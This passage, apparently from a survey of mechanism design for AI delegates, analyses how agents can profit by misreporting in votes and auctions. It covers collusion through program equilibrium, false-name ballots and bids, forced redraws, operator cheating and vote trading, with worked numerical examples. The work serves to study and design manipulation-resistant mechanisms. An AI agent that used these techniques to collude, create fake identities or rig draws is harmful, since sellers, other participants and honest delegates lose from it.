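A delegate still does best to name its firm's true favourite, because that name matters only if the lottery takes place. But the best consensus option to name depends on what the other delegates will name. Suppose a second compromise is worth 0.95 to one firm and 0.6 to each of the others. If that firm's delegate can convincingly commit to naming only the second compromise, the other nine do best to name it too, because 0.6 is better than the 0.1 they expect from the lottery. That firm gains 0.05, and total welfare falls from 9 to 6.35.

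## Proofs about what a more skilled strategist can gain within the rules

An AI delegate may predict the other participants better than any person could, and it can test thousands of reports before submitting one. How much this helps depends on the rule. Some proofs of truthfulness hold however skilled the participants are, while others apply only if participants are limited in what they know, calculate or bother to do. The table covers one delegate acting alone, since joint deviations and tampering with the random draw require separate models.

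| Guarantee | What it assumes about the delegate | What greater skill can gain through misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy-proof or universally truthful | Nothing about its skill | Nothing |
| Truthful in expectation | It maximises its average payoff in the designer's units and cannot foresee the draw | Nothing, if the assumption holds |
| Bayesian incentive compatible | It predicts the others no better than the designer assumed, and they report honestly | More, the better it predicts |
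| Weakly strategy-proof | It does not exploit its principal's exact utilities | The full gain from any lie that suits those utilities |
| Approximately strategy-proof | It ignores gains below a set size | Up to that size in each decision |
| Lies are hard to compute | It cannot find the profitable lies that exist | The full gain from any lie it finds |
| Obviously strategy-proof | Nothing, and even a weak reasoner can see that truth is best | Nothing |

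### When there is no profitable lie

Under a strategy-proof rule, even the most skilled delegate cannot profit by lying, but skill can still matter when a lie harms a rival without changing the liar's own outcome. Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction values an item at $100 and its rival bids $120. If the bidder's delegate can predict the rival's bid accurately, it can bid $119. It still loses and pays nothing, but the rival pays $119 instead of $100. The bidder gains nothing within the auction, so the rule is still strategy-proof. But if the two firms also compete for customers, the bidder may benefit from leaving its rival $19 poorer. A delegate that forecasts poorly would risk bidding above $120 and winning at a loss.

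### Risk and the units of the payoff

Truthfulness in expectation depends less on a delegate's skill than on what it is trying to maximise. In the half-price sale of the express-delivery slot, where a higher report wins more often but pays more, a firm that values the slot at $60 faces these lotteries:

| Report | Chance of buying | Profit if it buys | Average profit | Average square root of profit |
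|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 40% | $40 | $16 | 2.5 |
| $60 (true value) | 60% | $30 | $18 | 3.3 |
| $80 | 80% | $20 | $16 | 3.6 |
| $100 | 100% | $10 | $10 | 3.2 |

The last column shows why the risk-averse firm mentioned earlier does best by reporting $80. A delegate told to get the slot at a profit of at least $10 would report $100, because that always succeeds. In both cases, a more capable delegate is more likely to find the profitable misreport.

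A universally truthful rule avoids this problem because participants behave the same way whatever their attitude to risk. But *Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents* (2013) points out that the best achievable result is different when participants are risk-averse, so a guarantee of coming close to the risk-neutral optimum may no longer be meaningful.

Payments can also fix a rule that is truthful only in expectation. The proof in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* uses a mechanism that insures firms against the random draw. It calculates the average profit of a firm with the reported value, then adjusts the payments so that a truthful firm gets that profit whatever the draw. In the slot sale, a firm that reports $60 pays $42 if it gets the slot and receives $18 if it doesn't, so a truthful firm always gains $18. If it reported $80 instead, it would gain $12 with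 the slot and $32 without it. Its average gain would still be $16, but it would now also bear a risk that it could avoid by reporting truthfully.

The repair fails for a delegate that likes risk. Suppose its utility is the square of its profit. Reporting $40 under the insured rule gives it a 40 percent chance of $28 and a 60 percent chance of $8, which it prefers to a certain $18. An agent trained to earn the highest profit in a field of competitors could behave this way, because a safe middling result would never win. The repair also requires the mechanism to pay firms that get nothing and to calculate each firm's average profit, which it can only estimate by sampling in some complex auctions.

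Gibbard's strategy-proof lotteries for rankings need no such repair, because a different attitude to risk only changes the utilities behind a ranking.

### Better forecasts than the designer assumed

Under a Bayesian guarantee, better forecasts directly increase what a delegate can gain by lying. Take the two-firm slot sale, where the higher report wins and pays half of what it reported, and the rival's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. If the rival reports honestly, the $60 firm can earn the following:

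| What its delegate knows about the rival's value | Best report | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the range from $0 to $100 | $60 | $18 |
| Whether it is above or below $50 | $85 or $50 | About $23.60 |
| The exact value | Just above the rival's value | $35 |

With exact knowledge, the firm wins every time, including the 40 percent of cases in which the slot is worth more to the rival.

An honest firm also earns less when its rival has the better forecaster. If the rival's delegate correctly predicts that the firm will report $60, it can report slightly more whenever the slot is worth over $30 to its principal. The honest firm then wins only 30 percent of the time, and its average profit falls from $18 to $9.

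A second-price auction would remove this advantage at no cost to an honest firm. If the $60 firm reported truthfully, it would win 60 percent of the time and pay an average of $30 when it won. It would still average $18, and no forecast could raise that figure. Dube draws the same contrast between first-price and second-price auctions for automated bidders.

The stronger guarantee sometimes requires a rule that performs worse. In the uniform example of bilateral trade, the best rule that is truthful on average outperforms the best fixed price, but this advantage is assured only if neither delegate forecasts better than the designer assumed.

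In voting, weakening the truthfulness requirement may not widen the choice of rules much either. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) proves that if a lottery rule treats all voters alike, meets a weaker truthfulness requirement and nearly respects unanimity, it must work much like random dictatorship. Each option's chance of winning must be close to its share of first-place votes.

Designers may also be unable to make a Bayesian guarantee exact. A mechanism that plays equilibrium strategies for its participants must first find an equilibrium, and Dube notes that no efficient general method is known for finding one, or even for approximating one with very small error. Participants can gain by misreporting if the equilibrium is only approximate, so Dube recommends measuring that gain instead of assuming it is zero.

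### Gains too small for a person to notice

Some designers allow a small gain from lying. Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, call a rule *ε-strategy-proof* if no misreport can raise a voter's expected utility by more than *ε*, on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that people often forgo small gains because lying is unpleasant, finding a successful lie takes effort, or they are unsure how others will vote.

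The method turns any voting rule into a lottery that stays close to it. For each option, the mechanism counts how many votes would have to change for that option to win under the original rule. The winner's count is 0. Each option then gets a weight of 1 − *ξ* × (its count), or 0 if that is negative, where *ξ* = *ε*/(*k*(*k* + 1 + *ε*)) and *k* is the number of options. The mechanism draws an option with probability proportional to its weight. One voter can change each count by at most one, so a single lie can shift the probabilities only slightly.

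With three options and *ε* = 0.001, *ξ* is 1/12,003, so an option never wins if it is more than about 12,000 votes away from winning. In Birrell and Pass's example of an election with 100 million voters, the result would always be within 12,500 votes of the correct one, which they consider well within the normal error of counting votes.

Now suppose AI delegates cast those 100 million votes under the most-first-places rule, with these true first choices:

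- Alder has 40,005,000.
- Birch has 39,995,000.
- Cedar has 20,000,000, and all of Cedar's supporters prefer Birch to Alder.

With truthful votes, Birch is 5,001 votes from winning and has a 37 percent chance, while Cedar has no chance. A delegate that names Birch instead of Cedar raises Birch's chance by about 1 in 30,000. If Birch is worth $1 million more than Alder to its principal, the lie is worth about $33. Few people would study forecasts of the vote to gain $33, but a delegate could do so for much less than that. It only needs to know that Cedar can't win, not whether Alder or Birch is ahead.

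If 1 percent of the delegates for Cedar's supporters do this, Birch leads by 190,000 votes and wins for certain. The result is still within 12,500 votes of the correct one. If Alder's true lead were two million, a delegate would gain nothing by switching alone. But if it predicted that nearly two million others would also name Birch, it would gain by joining them, and Birch could win despite being a million votes away on the true preferences. The limit on the error applies to the reported votes, so it limits the error on the true preferences only if most voters forgo the small gains from misreporting.

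The designer can shrink the permitted gain only by accepting larger errors. Dividing *ε* by ten makes the possible error about ten times as large. With *n* voters, once *ε* falls below 1/(*nk*³), the only rules that qualify are Gibbard's mixtures of unilateral and duple rules. The method is of no use to five firms choosing among three suppliers, because the bound on the error is 14 votes even with *ε* = 1, which would permit a gain as large as the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

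### When lies exist but are hard to compute

Another approach is to accept that profitable lies exist and try to make them too hard to find. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) first showed that many familiar rules offer no such protection. A voter who knows all the other votes and wants a particular option to win can rank it first, then fill each lower place with any remaining option that does not stop it from winning. If no remaining option can fill a place, no ranking would have made the voter's chosen option win.

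This procedure finds the lie in the earlier example where a first place earned two points and a second place one. Truthful rankings gave Birch seven points and Alder six. A delegate that wants Alder to win puts it first, then tries Birch in second place. Birch still wins, so the delegate tries Cedar there instead. This takes a point from Birch, and Alder wins the tie.

Bartholdi and colleagues then found a rule for which this procedure fails. The *Copeland* rule scores each option by its head-to-head wins minus its losses. The second-order version breaks ties in favour of the option whose defeated opponents have the highest total score, and chess federations use similar tie-breaks. A voter who moves its favourite up may therefore help the rivals that beat that favourite. They proved that finding a successful lie under this rule is *NP-complete*, so every known method takes impractically long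 on some large cases.

The paper acknowledges limits to this protection. Its proof shows that some manipulable elections are hard to manipulate, but not how many. The paper compares its aim to that of cryptography, where a scheme should be reliably hard to break, not just in the worst case, and it concedes that good shortcuts for finding lies would weaken the idea.

### Why hardness in the worst case protects little

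A delegate needs to solve only the vote it is taking part in, which is usually a small problem when there are few options. Three suppliers can be ranked in six ways, and eight in 40,320. If the delegate knows or can predict the other votes, it can run the rule on every possible ranking and choose the one with the best result. The number of rankings becomes a serious obstacle only when there are many options.

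Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (2006), showed that a simple search often works even then. The search submits any ranking to a simulation of the rule and records the winner. It then tries ranking each other option first and the first winner last, stopping when the result changes. In the original supplier vote, the fifth delegate's truthful ranking elects Alder. Putting Birch first and Alder last elects Birch, so the delegate can find its lie on the second try.

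The search always succeeds if the manipulator can make exactly two options win and ranking an option higher helps it in the usual way. Conitzer and Sandholm generated 1,000 manipulable elections for each setting they tested. With three options and votes that were noisy versions of a common ranking, nearly all the elections met these conditions once there were many other voters, under every rule they tested. With completely random votes, the share was still above 70 percent. Choosing a rule whose winner is hard to compute does not prevent this kind of manipulation, because the organisers must also compute the winner, and a delegate can use the same program.

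Those experiments included only elections that someone could manipulate. To find how common such elections are, researchers usually assume that all rankings are equally likely. In the original supplier vote, at least one delegate could gain by lying in 1,800 of the 7,776 possible combinations of rankings, or 23 percent.

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) considers each voter's chance of gaining by submitting a random ranking instead of their true one. It proves that, with three options, the sum of these chances over all voters stays above a fixed level however large the group, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners. Any one voter's chance can still be small. If the option with the most first places wins, the share of cases in which a given voter can gain by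 lying shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of voters.

With only three options, a delegate could try every ranking. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) extends the result to any larger number of options, where computing power could matter. It shows that a delegate can search for a useful misreport by randomly reshuffling four neighbouring options in its ranking. The chance of success falls at most polynomially as voters and options increase, so computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely."

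Mossel and Rácz's bound is far too small to show that successful lies are common. For five voters and three options, it guarantees only that the manipulable share is above some number smaller than 1 in 10^165, while the supplier vote's actual share is 23 percent. They did not try to make the bound tight. It is useful because it rules out a reasonable rule under which opportunities for successful lies disappear exponentially fast.

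Finding a successful lie may still be computationally hard in practice. Real preferences are not uniformly random, and Friedgut and colleagues note that perhaps only a few voters can find a successful lie efficiently. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) also notes that many theoretical results on easy manipulation are limited in scope. But even a rule that is hard to manipulate in theory can be easy to manipulate in experiments. Finding a lie is NP-complete under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. Yet *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) reports that Toby Walsh found the rule easy to manipulate in practice.

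In a large secret ballot, the main obstacle to manipulation may be a lack of information. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* points out that the efficient searches generally assume the manipulator knows everyone else's preferences. Better forecasts of those preferences would weaken this obstacle, and once someone has written a program that exploits the forecasts, any number of delegates can run copies of it.

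A related form of protection relies on voters reasoning poorly. A rule is *not obviously manipulable* if no lie has a better best case or a better worst case than the truth. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) proves that, with at least three voters, a rule meets this definition if it elects any option ranked first by all voters or all but one. Under such a rule, the other voters can make any option win by all ranking it first, whatever the remaining voter reports, so all of that voter's possible reports have the same best and worst cases. The original supplier vote is not obviously manipulable, but the fifth delegate's lie still works, because a delegate that can predict the other votes doesn't need to compare best and worst cases.

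### Rules designed for weak reasoners

Other designers have worried that participants will fail to see that honesty is best. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes an experiment with two auction formats that are equivalent in theory. People bid for a prize, knowing its cash value to them. In sealed-bid second-price auctions, the price matched the theoretical prediction at most 20 percent of the time, even though each person played 30 rounds. In ascending auctions, where the price rises until only one bidder remains, it matched 76 percent of the time.

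Li's explanation is that the ascending auction requires less reasoning about cases. Suppose a bidder values an item at $40 and the price has reached $30. Quitting yields nothing, while staying in until $40 yields a profit or, at worst, nothing. With a sealed bid, the bidder has to work out that bidding $50 instead of $40 would change the outcome only if the highest rival bid were between those figures, and that winning would then lose money.

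A rule is *obviously strategy-proof* if, at any point where a participant could first depart from the truthful strategy, the worst result of staying truthful is at least as good as the best result of departing. Every such rule is also strategy-proof, but some strategy-proof rules, such as sealed-bid second-price auctions, are not obviously strategy-proof.

Random serial dictatorship, also known as random priority, is obviously strategy-proof if participants choose in turn instead of submitting rankings. Each firm sees the remaining delivery slots on its turn and takes one, so choosing its favourite is plainly best. In experiments Li describes, people reached the truthful outcome 93 percent of the time when they chose in turn and 64 percent when they submitted rankings. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan proved that, without payments, random priority is the only rule that is obviously strategy-proof,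 efficient and symmetric between participants.

Pycia and Troyan also noticed that Li's definition assumes participants can plan their own future moves. If White could force a win in chess, every winning strategy would be obviously dominant because its worst case is a win, even though finding one would be hard. They proposed a stronger requirement that does not assume people fully understand how their future actions will affect the outcome (*Simple dominance of fixed priority top trading cycles*, 2022). Random priority meets this requirement because each participant chooses only once.

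Ron and Schoepflin (2025), in *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, study auctions of several items. Without randomization, an obviously strategy-proof mechanism for ten bidders and ten items can guarantee only a tenth of the best possible total value, even if each bidder wants just one item. This is because, when the mechanism consults the first bidder, it has no information about the others and cannot offer that bidder an obviously best choice.

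Lotteries over obviously strategy-proof rules do much better. They sample some bidders at random and use their information to set a price for each item. This guarantees about 37 percent of the best total when each bidder wants one item, and 25 percent when bidders add up the values of the items they get. Bidders don't have to reason about the lottery, since reporting truthfully is obviously best whichever rule the mechanism draws. But no such lottery can guarantee more than 87.5 percent in either setting, while an ordinary strategy-proof auction achieves 100 percent.

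The designer can avoid that loss if delegates can do the case-by-case reasoning. If they reliably see that truthful bidding is best in a sealed-bid auction, the designer can use the ordinary strategy-proof rule and get the full value. More skilled delegates would then behave more as the theory predicts. Language models do not yet follow this pattern consistently. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that language models report truthfully more often than people in comparable settings, but not always more often under strategy-proof rules than under others.

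Obvious strategy-proofness can still help capable delegates when they cannot inspect the whole mechanism. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission completed an auction that paid television stations to give up their broadcasting rights. The auction offered each station a falling price, and a station could quit at any time and keep its rights. The software that set the offers had to check interference among up to 3,000 stations, and most bidders lacked the computing power to verify its calculations. They could still see that they should stay in while the price exceeded the value of their rights and quit once it fell below that value, because this did not depend on how the software worked.

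More skilled delegates are also more likely to notice when a claim of strategy-proofness is false. Li gives two examples of false claims, both apparently honest mistakes. The programme that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs once claimed that its procedure made truthful rankings best for applicants, and Google claimed that its early advertising auctions were strategy-proof. People who believed these claims may have reported truthfully when lying would have served them better. A delegate able to check the rules could have worked out which lies were profitable.

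## Models of collusion, fake participants and rigged draws

Strategy-proofness rules out profitable lies by a participant that acts alone, submits one report and faces an unrigged draw. Each of these assumptions can fail with AI agents. Delegates can coordinate, a principal can run many copies of its delegate, and whoever operates the software that makes the draw can rig it.

### A pact that every principal wants

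In the ten-firm example, each firm values its private favourite at 1 and the common compromise at 0.9. If all ten delegates report honestly under random dictatorship, each firm's expected value is 0.1. If they all agree to name the compromise instead, each firm gets 0.9. But if one delegate breaks this pact and names its firm's favourite, the firm gets that favourite one time in ten and the compromise otherwise, for an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91.

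| Firms naming the compromise | Expected value to each of them | Expected value to each firm naming its favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.90 | – |

A firm gains 0.01 by naming its favourite, whatever the others do, and lowers the payoff of each of the other nine by 0.09. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does best by defecting, although all would be better off if all cooperated. The pact is unstable because random dictatorship is strategy-proof.

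A rule is *group strategy-proof* if no group can misreport in a way that helps some members and hurts none. Any single dictatorship is group strategy-proof when no participant ranks two options equally, because the dictator already gets its favourite. A lottery over dictatorships can fail to be, as the example of the ten firms shows. *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) gives a similar example with two auctions that are each group strategy-proof. If a coin toss decides which auction to run, two bidders who value the item at $11 expect a profit of $1 each if both bid honestly and $5 each if both bid $2.

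*SoK* (2026), which covers infrastructure for markets of AI agents, measures resistance to collusion using the size of the largest coalition considered and the most that such a coalition can gain in total. In the ten-firm example, a pair of firms can gain 0.16 and all ten can gain 8. Trying to minimise these figures would mean blocking a pact that helps everyone, so it also matters who loses when a coalition gains.

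### Delegates that can read each other's code

A contract could enforce the pact. If the firms learn only which supplier won, they can catch a defector only when the mechanism draws that firm, which has then gained 0.1 by defecting. A penalty worth slightly more than 0.1 on any firm whose private favourite wins is therefore enough to deter defection. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes legal contracts as conditional commitments, since each party is bound only if the others are.

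Software might achieve the same thing without a court. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and a player that submits anything else faces defection, so neither player gains by switching alone. A set of programs with this property is a *program equilibrium*.

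The ten delegates could all submit the same program, containing a list of the firms' favourites. If all ten program texts match, each program names the compromise. Otherwise, each names the favourite listed for its own firm. A delegate that defects alone now gets 0.1 instead of 0.91.

Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to hurt it. Each firm can secure 0.1, because it always keeps a tenth of the draw. The programs could therefore sustain the common compromise, but they could also sustain the second compromise described earlier, which is worth 0.95 to one firm and 0.6 to each of the others. The delegates would still have to bargain over which pact to enforce.

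Matching texts is also fragile, since one extra space breaks the pact. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that cooperate if they can find a proof that the other program will cooperate with them. Two such programs cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma experiments, giving programs more information about each other increased cooperation.

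Programs can also simulate each other. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, each program has a small chance of cooperating without running one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that this simple method fails with three players, because each simulation starts almost two more on average. With ten delegates, each simulation would start almost nine more.

Language models can read strategic code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, which much stronger models have since overtaken, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. But reading a program helps only if that program casts the vote. A language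 model's behaviour is much harder to predict than a short program's, so delegates that want to bind themselves would have to let the mechanism run the programs they have shown each other.

### Pacts at someone else's expense

Nobody loses from the ten-firm pact, but bidders in an auction usually collude at the seller's expense. Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction value an item at $100, $90 and $40. If they all bid honestly, the first wins and pays $90. If the second agrees to bid nothing, the first pays $40, and the two can split the $50 that the seller loses.

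This *bidding ring* is more stable than the ten-firm pact. The second bidder gains nothing by breaking its promise, because it would have to pay $100 to win an item worth $90 to it. But it must trust the first bidder to hand over its share afterwards.

Some rings don't need a side payment. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example in which two bidders compete for two goods under the payment rule described earlier, where each pays the loss it imposes on the others. The first bidder values the goods at 10 and 9 separately and at 18 together. The second has the same values with the goods reversed. If both report honestly, each gets its preferred good at a price of 8 and gains 2. If each claims to want only its preferred good, each pays nothing and gains 10, and the seller's revenue falls from 16 to 0.

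Neither bidder gains by going back to truthful reports, because it already gets its preferred good for free. But it loses nothing either, and its honesty would cost its partner 8. A delegate trained to report truthfully whenever lying brings no gain would therefore break up this ring.

### Auctions that resist collusion

Group strategy-proofness gives limited protection if colluders can pay each other. Goldberg and Hartline describe a rule for sharing a fixed cost of $100 that serves only the largest group whose members are each willing to pay an equal share. Suppose one person values the service at $0.99, 98 people at $1 and one at $100. If everyone reports honestly, only the last person gets the service and pays the full $100, for a gain of zero. If the first person claims to value it at $1, all 100 people get it for $1 each. The first person loses one cent and the last gains $99. The rule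 still counts as group strategy-proof because a member of the coalition loses, but a two-cent payment from the last person to the first would make both better off.

Goldberg and Hartline therefore ask when no coalition can increase its members' total gain. They prove that for buyers who each want one item or service, a rule prevents every pair from gaining on average by colluding only if each buyer's chance of getting the item doesn't depend on the other buyers' bids. In practice, this means a posted price. Such a rule also prevents larger coalitions from gaining.

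The requirement reduces the value a rule can guarantee when items are scarce. Suppose a rule always secures at least half of the best possible value from selling one item to three bidders. If only one bidder wants the item, that bidder must get it with a probability of at least one half. The same must hold for each bidder when all three want it, because the others' bids can't affect a bidder's chance. The rule would then have to sell at least 1.5 items on average, but there is only one. With enough bidders, the same argument rules out any fixed share above zero.

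Randomization can partly protect against collusion. Goldberg and Hartline design auctions in which, for most random draws, no small coalition can gain. One sets a single price based on how many bidders would pay each possible price, after rounding each count down to the nearest point on a randomly shifted scale (for example, one where each point is twice the previous one). Five colluders can change a count of 1,000 by at most five, which rarely moves it past a point on the scale. For a count of *n* and *t* colluders, the chance that they can change the rounded figure is log₂((*n* + *t*)/(*n* − *t*)), which is 1.4 percent in this example. For two colluders and a count of ten, it is 58 percent, so the method suits large markets but not small groups.

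The protection is also weaker against a delegate that maximises its average profit. These auctions use the bids to set prices, so the theorem about fixed prices implies that a colluding pair can sometimes gain on average by lying. When the number of items is limited, the proof guarantees only 1/32 of the best possible total value.

### One principal, many ballots

If one firm submits ten extra ballots to the ten-firm lottery, it holds 11 of the 20 ballots, and its chance of being the dictator rises from 10 to 55 percent. It doesn't have to misstate its preference on any of them.

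If every firm can submit fake ballots, they all waste money competing. Suppose a fake ballot costs a thousandth of what a firm's favourite outcome is worth. In equilibrium, each firm submits about 90 ballots. Its chance of being the dictator is still 10 percent, but it has spent 8.9 percent of the favourite's value to keep a chance worth 10 percent of that value.

A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by taking part under several names. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every false-name-proof lottery rule for rankings that treats all options alike and never gives anyone a reason to stay away. Each such rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if they disagree.

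These rules barely respond to the votes. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example in which 100 voters prefer one of two options and a single voter prefers the other, yet each option wins half the time. In the ten-firm example, the firms disagree about every pair of suppliers, so each of the 11 suppliers has an equal chance of being chosen whatever the delegates report.

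Restricting preferences doesn't help much against fake ballots. In the earlier vote on a delivery day, the median of the five reports was the 8th. The firm that wants the 20th can move the result there by adding four fake ballots. Chance helps in some related problems. When a group chooses two locations on a line, the best false-name-proof rule without chance picks the leftmost and rightmost reports, which duplicates can't affect. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) reports that lotteries can do better.

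Making extra ballots costly can help more. Mazorra Roig (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, notes that most research assumes extra identities are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, show that if each extra vote has a cost, a false-name-proof rule for two options can pick the majority's choice with probability approaching 1 as the number of voters grows. However, Mazorra Roig also shows that some otherwise false-name-proof mechanisms fail if a participant can commit its fake identities to a strategy that others can see, an ability that program equilibrium also depends on.

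### False names in auctions

In a second-price auction for one item, an extra bid can only raise the price its owner pays. False names become useful when an auction sells several items that some bidders want as a package. Yokoo and colleagues give an example in which one bidder values each of two goods at 7 and another values only the pair, at 12. Under the standard payment rule, the first bidder wins both goods and pays 12. If it bids for each good under a different name, it pays only 5 per good, or 10 in total, because the bid of 7 under the other name already covers part of the rival's 12.

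A bidder using false names can also win items that a rival values more. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a bidder that values a pair of items at $80 and faces a rival that values the pair at $100. If the first bidder bids $80 for each item under a separate name, it wins both and pays $40 in total.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof auction of this kind can always give the goods to the bidders who value them most. Suppose such an auction exists, and two bidders each want a different good at 7 while a third wants only the pair, at 12. The first two must win, and each can pay at most about 5, because a bidder with a value just above 5 would also have to win and could not pay more than its value. A single bidder that values each good at 7 must therefore get both for at most about 10, or it would bid under two names. But then a bidder that values each good at 5.5, and so should lose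 to the third bidder, could profit by claiming to value each at 7 and buying both for about 10, which a false-name-proof auction must not allow.

Resistance to collusion and resistance to false names are separate properties. Yokoo and colleagues give the example of a rule that sells one item at a fixed price to a randomly chosen bidder who is willing to pay it. The rule is group strategy-proof, but a bidder can raise its chance of winning by entering under two names.

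### Verifying identity

Given these theorems, designers of multi-option votes have little choice but to check who is taking part. Conitzer and Yokoo discuss several methods, including identity numbers, limits on registrations from one internet address, and searches for clusters of accounts with few links to genuine users. They also discuss tests that people pass easily and computers do not, but these would not suit a mechanism meant to admit AI delegates.

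The check also has to count principals, because two delegates running the same model may represent different firms, while a thousand delegates with different names and models may all work for one firm. It may not be necessary to check everyone. Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, studies procedures that first examine the reports, then check whether certain groups of them came from different participants, and discard some if they did not. The aim is to check only as much as is needed to ensure that participants gain nothing by using false names.

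### Who controls the draw

A firm with a 10 percent chance of being the dictator can raise it to 19 percent by forcing one redraw if it loses. It wins the first draw 10 percent of the time and the redraw in 10 percent of the remaining 90 percent of cases. With up to ten redraws, its chance would be 69 percent. A firm might get a redraw by reporting a technical fault, disputing the list of participants or dropping its connection.

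The firms could share control of the draw. Each delegate picks a digit from 0 to 9, and the last digit of the sum determines which firm is the dictator. If even one delegate picks its digit at random and the others can't react to it, every firm has an equal chance. To prevent reactions, each delegate first publishes a cryptographic *commitment*, which hides the digit until the delegate reveals it and prevents the delegate from changing it.

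The last delegate to open its envelope still has an advantage, because it can work out the result before anyone else and refuse to open the envelope if its firm has lost. If a refusal leads to a redraw, the firm's overall chance of winning is again 19 percent. A deposit makes refusal unprofitable if the firm would forfeit more than the redraw is worth to it, which is 0.1 in the ten-firm example. Excluding the firm from the redraw also works if the firm acts alone, but it could still refuse in order to help an ally.

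Public randomness avoids this problem. The firms can number themselves, submit their reports, and use a digit that an outsider with no stake publishes afterward, such as one from a national lottery draw. They have to fix every detail in advance, including which digit counts and what happens if the lottery is postponed.

Agents should also submit their reports before the draw. Rules that are truthful only in expectation depend on this order. It helps under random dictatorship too, because anyone who knew in advance which firm would be the dictator could buy the decision by bribing only that firm.

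### When the operator is tempted to cheat

The operator of a mechanism may also care about the result. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study an auctioneer who communicates privately with each bidder and can break the rules if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. Such a deviation is *safe*. For example, if the top two bids in a second-price auction are $100 and $80, the auctioneer can charge the winner $99 and claim that someone else bid $99. A mechanism is *credible* if the operator does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation.

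Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction designed to maximise revenue can have any two of three properties, but not all three. They assume that bidders' values are independent and similarly distributed, and that only the winner pays.

| Auction | Each bidder acts only once | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

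A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer can't inflate the price by inventing a rival. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer could pretend that a rival is still bidding, but the real bidder might then quit and leave the item unsold. With a well-chosen minimum price, this risk outweighs the possible gain. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the first-price auction loses its credibility if the seller has private information about its own costs, while the ascending auction can still be credible.

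By the same test, a random dictatorship with a private draw isn't credible if the operator has a favourite supplier. The operator can announce any supplier that at least one firm named, and every other firm will see a result that an honest draw could have produced. Under majority rule, publishing the reports is enough to expose cheating because anyone can recount them, but with a lottery the operator must also let participants check the draw.

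Cheating takes a long time to detect, even when the draw is repeated. If an operator doubled a supplier's chance from 10 to 20 percent in a weekly draw, that supplier would win about ten times a year instead of five. In an honest draw, the supplier would still win ten or more times in 3 percent of years, so one year's record might raise suspicion but would not prove much.

### Favours, bribes and repeated votes

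Strategy-proofness also assumes that a report affects a principal only through the outcome of that one decision. If the original five firms use random dictatorship, naming Birch instead of Cedar lowers the fifth firm's expected value by 0.06, as calculated earlier. A firm that values Birch at 1 and Cedar at 0 gains 0.2 from the switch. If that firm offers to return the favour at next month's vote, when their positions are reversed, the fifth firm can accept and give up 0.06 now for 0.2 later. The fifth firm gains from lying if it believes there is more than a 30 percent chance that the other firm will keep its word.

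Repeated voting can also sustain the ten-firm pact. Suppose the firms agree to name the compromise at every vote until someone's private favourite wins, and to report honestly from then on. A firm that defects gains 0.01 but has a one-in-ten chance of ending the pact, in which case it would lose 0.8 at every later vote. Keeping the pact is worthwhile if each vote has at least a one-in-nine chance of being followed by another.

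Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, describe promises of payment that change what everyone does but never come due. They propose using such promises to steer principals towards better choices of AI agent, but a supplier could use the same method to buy a vote cheaply.

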